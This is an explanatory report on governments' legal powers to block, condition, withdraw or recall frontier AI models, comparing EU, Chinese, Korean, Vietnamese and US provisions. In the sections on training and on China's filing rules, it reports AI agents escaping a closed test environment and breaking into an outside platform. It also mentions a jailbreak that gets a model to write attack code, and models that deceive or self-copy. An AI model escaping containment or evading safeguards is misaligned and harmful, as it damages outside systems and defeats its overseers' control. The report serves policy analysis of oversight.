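# Existing legal powers to block, condition or recall frontier AI models

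## What it takes to block, condition or recall a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Governments hold several kinds of legal power over such models. If officials decided that a particular model was dangerous, what they could lawfully order would depend on the country and the law they used. It would depend at least as much on where the model was, because an order that would work one day can be useless the next if the developer has published the model in between.

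*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews forty AI-governance instruments, ranging from statutes to company policies, and finds only seven with a binding provision for halting an AI system or service: two from China, two from South Korea, and one each from the EU, Vietnam and California. California's provision covers only a licensee who has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. The review doesn't count general laws, which can matter more. The US government used export control law to force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

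Blocking a model means forbidding its release or access to it, before or after launch. Conditioning it means allowing release only to stated users, or only with stated safeguards or tests. Withdrawing it means stopping further supply, and recalling it means also taking back what users already have.

### From the training run to published weights

During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through many chips to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. An order to halt training would prevent the capability from ever existing, but it would rest partly on guesswork because nobody can fully test an unfinished model. EU law addresses training indirectly. The European Commission's guidelines for model providers, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run". The law firm Freshfields notes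 that developers of models with systemic risk (the EU's category for the most capable general models) must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout that lifecycle. However, the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. The duties therefore seem to apply from the training run onward if a model is intended for the market, but they may not apply to a model that never leaves the laboratory.

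The next stage is internal use, when staff work with the finished model and it may carry out long tasks on its own. An order at this stage can reach nearly every copy, because all of them should be on machines that the developer owns or rents. But many laws apply only from release, and harm can occur before then. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in an internal cyber test escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to the investigation that Perez cites. A ban on releasing the model would not have prevented this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* page, EU rules do cover a model used in internal processes if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union.

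Many developers then give access to a limited group. Conditions work best at this stage because the developer knows who the users are. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small set of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A government could order a similar arrangement if it had the power.

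With a hosted public release, anyone can use the model, but the weights stay on servers that the provider controls. Users send requests to those servers and receive only the answers, so the provider can switch the model off within hours without any action by users. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, lists four sizes of intervention: slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring one version with notice, and shutting down the whole platform. In an October 2026 letter to California's governor, reported in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*, Anthropic argued that disabling one agent or cutting off one customer works better than a switch for an entire model. Anthropic sells the models in question, so it has a stake in which approach is adopted. A popular model often runs on several companies' servers, and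 *Beyond Training* describes separate retirement procedures at Amazon's and Google's cloud services. An order addressed only to the developer may therefore need those hosts to cooperate.

Once a developer puts an open-weight model online, anyone with enough computing power can download the files, run them and pass them on, and the developer may never know. An order can still make the developer take down its own download page and cancel the next version, but it cannot bring back the copies. Perez points out that outsiders also cannot readily confirm that someone has deleted a copy, because weights copy quickly and further training can make a model derived from them hard to recognise. The US deletion orders he discusses rely on a sworn statement from the company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper that proposes supervising AI laboratories by contract, lists product recall among the familiar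 safety tools that do not work for frontier AI, for this reason. A block is fully effective only before the upload, although some laws can still reach individuals who hold copies.

### Model, system and service

Lawyers also distinguish between models, systems and services. The model is the trained weights. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface or tools. The European Commission explains that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it has some form of interface. A service is the offer of a system to users, such as a chatbot with accounts and terms of use. One model can be used in thousands of systems and services, so the target of an order determines how much is shut down. If a regulator suspends one chatbot, the same model can keep running in all the other systems and services.

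Perez reproduces the wording of the provisions below, and they differ on nearly every point.

| Provision | Who may act | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | A general-purpose model's availability on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale | A system breaks the Act and presents a risk | The system's availability, and its use after a recall |
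| China, generative AI measures of 2023, Article 21 | The regulators responsible | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | The service |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The running technology or service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Competent state agency | A serious incident | The system |

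The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Recalling a system means getting it back from those who deployed it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a *model*, but the Act does not define what that means. For a hosted model, recall can sensibly be read as disabling the model, which the provider is able to do, but no definition would make recall achievable for a model whose weights have been published.

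### Seven questions to put to any power

Perez proposes four questions for any legal power to stop a machine: what can someone physically interrupt, who has the authority, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. A government or a developer in an actual dispute would also want to know about deadlines, penalties and appeals. Seven questions cover most of the ground:

1. Who may act?
2. What triggers the power?
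3. Who must prove what?
4. How fast does it work?
5. Whom and what does it reach?
6. What happens if the company refuses?
7. Which court reviews the order, and when?

Whether a regulator can use a power often depends on its trigger and the burden of proof. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft with immediate effect, before anyone had established the cause. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, on condition that each one first received specified fixes. The regulator could ground the fleet on preliminary evidence, but required proof that the risk was gone before letting it return. A power that applies only after a serious incident, like Vietnam's, is much less useful to officials when the evidence is a worrying test result.

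The scope of an order is hard to get right. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access (Maldonado, 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*). A court can also block an order for being too broad. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order against all models above a certain size could meet the same objection. The department then withdrew its moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first moratorium and not the department's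 power to impose one.

### Approval, order, fine and pressure

People speak loosely of a government "blocking" a model when they may mean any of four things.

Where approval is required before release, the developer may not launch a model until an authority agrees. The developer therefore has to justify the release, and the authority loses little from delay. China's filing and security assessment for generative AI services works roughly this way. In the United States, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to models before release, but expressly withholds any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

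When an official has the power to order a stop, the model is lawful until the official uses that power, and the official must first show that the legal condition for doing so is met.

Fining a developer for a breach does not stop its model from running. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act penalise developers that fail to report a critical safety incident, but neither law lets anyone interrupt the model. Fines can also be used to enforce an order. A provider that ignores a measure under Article 93 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Whether that is enough to make the company comply depends on how much it expects to earn by ignoring the measure.

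A government can delay a model through informal pressure, without a statute. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, though it did so under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, mentions reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. By October, Conner (2026) was using the word "licensing" for the administration's framework in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that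 the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

The seven questions explain much of that unease. A private request has no published trigger, nobody has to prove anything, and a court may find no order to review. Such pressure works quickly but can fail at the worst moment. *Who Can Say No?* points out that contracts bind only those who sign them, and that a laboratory facing a stop to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. A laboratory could surely avoid a private request in the same ways.

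### One hosted model, a week after launch

Suppose an American company launches a hosted model with users in the EU, China, Korea, Vietnam and the United States. A week later, researchers show that a short prompt can bypass the model's safeguards and get it to write working attack code for widely used software. Nobody has yet used the model in an attack.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but the process is not designed to be completed in a day. The Commission would probably begin by demanding documents, stating its purpose and a deadline, as its *Article 91* page describes. It could then evaluate the model; its *Article 92* page provides for independent experts and for access through the model's programming interface or source code. If the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the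 Union, the Commission could request safeguards. It could also request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and on the wording of Article 93 alone, that step does not require an evaluation. The company might instead offer commitments, which the Commission could make binding.

Chinese regulators would look for a violation of the 2023 measures. They could then warn the company or order a correction, and suspend the service if the company refused or the circumstances were serious. In Korea, the head of any central agency could request an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Attack code for hospital equipment might meet that test, but code for stealing customer records probably would not. The company would have to comply unless it had good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies, with no institution behind it, could meet an emergency.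 Vietnam's agencies would arguably have to wait, since no serious incident has happened. A transitional power lets them act on risk alone, but it covers systems already in operation before the law took effect in March 2026, so it would not apply to a model launched last week.

No federal AI statute lets officials order a halt in this case. They could ask the company to act or look for a general law that applies. California currently has no power to order a halt either, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, though a state report in November 2026 recommended emergency orders that would take effect immediately while a court reviewed them. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to intervene. The threshold, according to The News International's *What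 Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, is an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A demonstration by researchers might well not meet that threshold.

The company could itself switch off the model that same Monday. But if it had published the weights at launch, people would have had a week to copy them, and an order to the company would not remove those copies.

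## China's filing and security assessment before public release

China reviews most generative AI services before their public release, a step the EU does not require for general-purpose models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the governing regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August. A provider assesses the safety of its service, files it with the CAC and receives a number that it must show to users.

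The Measures regulate services, and a model comes under review only because someone wants to offer it to the public.

### Which services must file

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, the rules apply whether users reach the model through an app or a programming interface.

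The Measures do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The April 2023 draft had not spelled out this exclusion. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) welcomed it in *平衡与发展* because it lightened the burden on model development and on companies that use AI only for their own staff. The exclusion also leaves a gap, because the Measures would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that ran an unreleased model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

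Article 17 limits the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures do not define this phrase, which comes from older internet law. A 2018 CAC regulation applies it to forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short video and live streaming, and to any other service that lets the public express opinions or can move people to take particular actions.

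In practice, the rules cover many AI products that a literal reading would leave out. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) lists some of the applications that completed the lighter of the two procedures in May and June 2026, including a dictionary, a ride-hailing company's customer service assistant and a hospital's wellbeing product. (Sabio writes for a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market.) If a dictionary goes through the procedure, a general chatbot built on a frontier model surely must too.

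The test does not depend on a model's capability, so a modest model that powers a music app needs a filing even though a far stronger one kept in the laboratory does not.

### From self-assessment to filing number

The provider first assesses its own service, checking where the training data came from, how the model answers test questions, and what happens when a user asks for something illegal. Its filing typically contains a report on that assessment, the user agreement, the data labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.

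The provider submits the file to the CAC's local office, usually at provincial level, which checks it and may test the model. The CAC then does its own review at national level. If satisfied, it completes the filing, issues a number and adds the service to a public list. The provider must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. Article 17 also requires the provider to report changes and to cancel the filing when the service ends.

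If an application directly calls a model with a completed filing, its provider follows a shorter process, registering with the local office and getting an online launch number. According to Sabio's guide, this normally avoids a full review of the underlying model's training process and data, although the application still needs its own content moderation, privacy protection and labelling. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026) distinguishes the two processes by control of the model, so a company that develops, fine-tunes or independently deploys one needs the full filing. A start-up that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers therefore needs the full filing, even if it hasn't changed the model.

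### Is a filing an approval?

On paper, China's filing requirement is a form of notification rather than a permit. Article 17 of the Measures refers providers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after it starts its service, and the authority has thirty working days to process a complete file. Article 23 deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under another law, which suggests that the drafters did not regard filing as a permit.

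In practice, however, filing can affect a foreign company's choice of model, hosting and launch date, according to Sabio, which adds that some companies may find their overseas model cannot get through. Regulators also pursue products that skip filing. The first phase of the CAC's 2025 national campaign against AI misuse targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime, which seems the right description for a public service built on its own model.

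The CAC reports the number of completed filings in its notices but gives no figures for refusals, abandoned applications or waiting times, so its refusal rate is unknown. The thirty-day limit in the algorithm rules is therefore a poor guide to how long the process takes for a large model.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of 20 November. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC thus completed 497 full filings in ten months, or about 50 a month, compared with 446 in all of 2025, or about 37 a month. These are counts of services, not models or companies, as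 ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) states.

Hundreds of services pass the review each year, but those totals don't show whether it would hold back a frontier model that officials thought dangerous.

A provider that cannot complete its filing has few obvious remedies. The Measures contain no appeal procedure, so the provider would have to rely on general administrative law. If its filing is still under review, it may also struggle to identify a decision it could challenge.

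### How many wrong answers a model may give

The tests have numerical pass marks. The current reference is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services that has applied since November 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended and not binding by itself, but a provider that wants a filing has strong reason to meet it. The standard developed from *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee.

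Compliance guides usually give these figures for the 2024 document. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers across 31 kinds of risk, a second bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and a third of at least 500 it should answer. The third bank prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything that sounds political. Testers draw a random sample from each bank.

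| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

Suppose a chatbot gives 80 unacceptable answers in the first test, answers 12 questions it should have refused in the second test, and refuses 20 of 300 harmless questions in the third. It passes the first two tests but fails the third, because a refusal rate of 6.7% is too high. The developer would have to make the model less cautious and test it again. This example uses the 2024 limits, but a provider filing now must use the 2025 standard.

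Percentages like these are suitable for offensive or politically forbidden text, where each bad answer does limited harm and regulators care about how common such answers are. They are poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because the model would still pass if one of the 12 bad answers were a workable method for making a pathogen more transmissible.

### Orders after release

Once a service is running, officials can inspect it. Article 19 requires the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms on request, and to give technical help. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem by measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities.

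Under Article 21 of the Measures, regulators first apply the penalties in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. They can issue warnings, order corrections or order suspension under the Measures themselves only where those statutes don't cover the violation. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out that the April 2023 draft of this article also included fines and permanent termination, which the final version removed.

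Suspension can still be quick. The Measures require no court order and set no standard of proof, and officials can skip the correction stage in "serious" circumstances. But officials do need a violation of the rules, and a provider that has properly filed, tested and labelled its service may not have committed one, even if its model later turns out to have an alarming new capability.

The first layer is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the gravest breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They also added an article on AI that, according to Mondaq, supports development of the technology while stressing ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article gives policy a basis in statute, but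 it is so general that officials would still need a more specific rule before they could stop a model.

Most enforcement so far has targeted applications. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 2,700 offending AI agents and over 820,000 pieces of content under the guidance of the city's internet regulator, according to Mondaq. That month the regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chatbot app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar material. Penalties across the country are mainly for content safety violations and missing filings, according to Mondaq.

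Newer rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. That month the South China Morning Post reported, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that the two companies planned to switch off such features. Their plans show that companies will withdraw a product before anyone orders them to. The market remains open, since the CAC's list for September and October includes one newly filed human-like service.

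### Blocking foreign services

The CAC can act against services offered from abroad without the provider's cooperation. Under Article 20, when such a service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC "shall notify the relevant organs to employ technical measures", which in practice means cutting off access from mainland networks. An overseas chatbot open to the mainland public without a filing already breaks the rules, so this condition is easy to meet.

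The order protects, or isolates, users in China but leaves the model running everywhere else. It does not affect weights that people in China have already downloaded.

In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft revision of the general rules for internet services that would tighten control over network access. Article 8 of the draft, printed in the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would forbid anyone to run an internet information service in China without approval from the telecommunications regulator. Article 14 would require companies that provide network access to check for that approval and refuse services that lack it. The draft would also create a blacklist, and serious offenders could be banned from the industry. One legal scholar quoted in CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) presents this as a way to deal with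 operators who reappear under a new company name. The comment period closed on 2 August, and UDN's *陸修「互聯網管理辦法」人工智慧將納入管理* reported later that month that the authorities had set no date for adoption.

### Forbidden content and catastrophic risk

Critics often describe the whole system as censorship presented as safety regulation, and much evidence supports them. Article 4 of the Measures begins with the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Zou and Zhang conclude that the Measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. Article 59 of the July 2026 draft would also require training on data that conforms to the Core Socialist Values.

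Official guidance on emergencies has a similar emphasis. In September 2025 the standards committee published a guide that sorts generative AI incidents into four grades. Mondaq's examples of incidents in the upper grades include serious violations of socialist values and large data leaks. A provider must report such an incident immediately if it recurs five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a harmful social effect.

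China's existing and proposed rules do address some severe AI risks. Article 4 also bans content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and a regulator could fairly apply that to a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon. Under the general section of the 2024 technical document, providers should watch for longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other bodies published draft ethics rules under which outside experts would conduct a second review of certain research. According to Mondaq, this includes work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. The rules would apply during research, before any service exists. The July 2026 draft on internet services would add a section on AI that, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见*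 (2026), strengthens the response to larger AI safety risks.

Chinese regulation thus now mentions frontier risks, and some of its procedures address them. But there is not yet a measured level of dangerous capability above which the CAC refuses a filing, equivalent to the 90% pass mark. An official could probably still block a model over dangerous capabilities by withholding its filing number, since the review is discretionary in practice, but the system was built mainly to check what chatbots say.

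### Open weights and models sent abroad

The Measures do not mention open-weight releases. Publishing weights does not in itself provide generated content to the public, so a developer that only uploads its model arguably has nothing to file. Whoever uses those weights to offer a public service in China must file instead. If the CAC objects to the model, it can refuse or suspend each of those services, but the Measures give it no power to recall the weights and do not cover foreign users.

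Export law is starting to fill part of that gap. China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In 2020 the government added algorithms to it, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's US assets. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a much larger change in Announcement 48, which would list 23 AI technologies. According to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

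The licence requirement for large models would cover the weights, important checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or use. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares with existing models:

- **At least 10^26 operations of training compute.** No released Chinese model is known to reach this. The largest are at around 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.
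- **At least 2 trillion parameters**, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Four Chinese models qualified in October 2026, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **"Global leading" capability**, meaning a place in the world's top ten. The ranking can be for overall performance but also for safety, training efficiency or number of calls, and the draft names no ranking body.

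The third test gives officials the most room, since a strong Chinese model will be in the top ten of something.

Export restrictions also depend on a model's training data. A model trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and then offered as a service could not be exported at all. For "important data", the next category down, JT&N describes a licence requirement with exceptions. One exception covers models that had no more than 0.1% important data in their training material and meet further safety conditions.

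Under the proposed export controls, how a model leaves the country would matter as much as what it can do. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Commerce Ministry's answers explaining the main cases.

| Way of reaching foreign users | Proposed treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, website or online software | Outside the export controls |
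| Lightweight version running on a local device | Outside the export controls |
| Installation on servers abroad | Export, licence needed |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but automatic |
| Publication as open source | Licence needed, but automatic |
| Technology already in the public domain | Outside the export controls |

The ministry presents the plan partly as a safety measure. It speaks of keeping AI under human control, and one of the proposed bans covers AI-driven generation of malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. But the exemptions fit a policy of protecting know-how better than one of containing dangerous models. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet, and a company could publish the model's weights under a licence that the ministry intends to grant almost as soon as the company applies. Automatic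 licensing would still give the government advance notice of a release, and officials could later exclude a model or a type of release from it.

These bans and licence requirements are not yet law. Comments closed on 15 November 2026, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes them as a proposal. The ministries could adopt them with little warning, as their previous change to the catalogue, set out in MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), took effect the day they published it.

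One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before the export, including for deals already under way. Registration is required when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control with Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

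Registration gives the government information but no express right to refuse. It is also unclear whether a developer must register before uploading open weights. JT&N gives the licensing of model weights as an example of what requires registration, and ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

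ChinaTalk expects the exemption for technology that is already public to encourage laboratories to release their largest open-weight models before the final catalogue appears. Models released that way would never need the licence.

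## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Developers do not need permission to launch a frontier model in the EU, but the AI Act imposes continuing duties on them. Article 88 gives the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission's powers range from requesting documents to requesting that a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. Since the summer of 2026, its procedural rules have also provided for urgent orders to stop a release.

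### Which models carry systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", and Article 51 provides two ways into that category. The first is for a model to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The largest known Chinese models, at about 2 × 10^25, exceed that threshold. The second is a Commission decision that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including parameter count, benchmark results and reach. It presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

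Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so a developer that plans to use 5 × 10^25 operations knows from the start that it will exceed the compute threshold. The Commission should receive its notification long before launch.

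The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must substantiate the argument. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative.

### The duties and the code of practice

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

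Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission's concerns include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

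The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety or society as a whole. A worrying test result can therefore be evidence of systemic risk before anyone is hurt. But the Act sets no level of danger at which a model becomes unlawful. Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate risks without specifying how much mitigation is enough.

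The code of practice is meant to help with that question. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Signing it is a voluntary way to show compliance and does not exempt a provider from the law. Its safety and security chapter, written for providers of systemic-risk models, commits signatories to write a safety framework, assess each model against their own criteria for acceptable risk, and report the results to the AI Office. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). The company makes that judgment first, and the AI Office can dispute it under Article 55.

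Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show by other means that it meets them.

### From an alert to an evaluation

Enforcement can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission isn't required to act on an alert and can act without one. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain under Article 89. *How to report an AI Act violation in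 the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a whistleblower tool that engineers and contractors can use to report anonymously.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information for it, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). A provider risks a fine if it ignores the demand or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

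Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states are represented.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets evaluators work with a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, in addition to the programming interfaces and source code that the Act mentions. They can get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that would track the Commission's access. Otherwise, the provider could watch the tests and might patch only the prompts the testers tried, leaving the underlying weakness in place.

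The same rules require the Commission to consider outside experts' ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could exclude useful experts, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for these companies.

### What Article 93 allows

The Commission can act on the results by requesting three kinds of measure from providers where "necessary and appropriate". Under point (a), it may request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there). Under point (b), it may request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Under point (c), it may request that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall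 the model".

Point (a) of the list omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties, so a request for better safeguards falls most naturally under point (b), which requires an evaluation first. On a literal reading, the Commission would need an evaluation to ask for a stronger filter but could ask for the whole model's withdrawal under point (c) without one.

A court would probably narrow that reading in an ordinary case, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission would have to explain why a milder measure would not work, which is hard without having tested the model. In an emergency, however, not having to test the model first could save weeks.

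Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding by decision and close the matter. For example, if a company agreed to withhold a model's cyber tools from new customers until an outside tester had confirmed a fix, the Commission could make that condition enforceable without proving a breach of the Act. Under the July procedural rules, the Commission can reopen fining proceedings if the company breaks the commitment, if the information it provided turns out to be misleading, or if the model's risks change significantly.

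### A request with a fine behind it

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider recall a model, which is a strange word for a recall power. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission as "requiring" corrective measures, which is firmer than the text. Article 93 also lets the Commission make commitments binding "by decision", so the drafters had stronger language available and did not use it for requests.

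Article 101 makes the measures requested under Article 93 largely enforceable. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request, even if the provider has broken no other rule. It may fine providers on the same basis for breaching the Act's other rules on general-purpose models, ignoring an information request or denying access for an evaluation. But the Commission cannot switch off a model itself, and Article 93 does not empower it to have network operators cut off a foreign service, as China can.

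For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion in the preceding financial year, the 3% maximum is €1.2 billion. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, so it may well impose less. If the model brings in €5 billion a year from European customers, even the maximum fine would equal less than three months of those sales.

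Article 101, as adopted in 2024, also does not provide for a penalty that grows with each day of refusal, although the procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments" when they set time limits. If no such penalty is available, the Commission would probably have to bring a second case against a company that paid its fine and kept the model running. For most companies, the request itself may be a greater threat than the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

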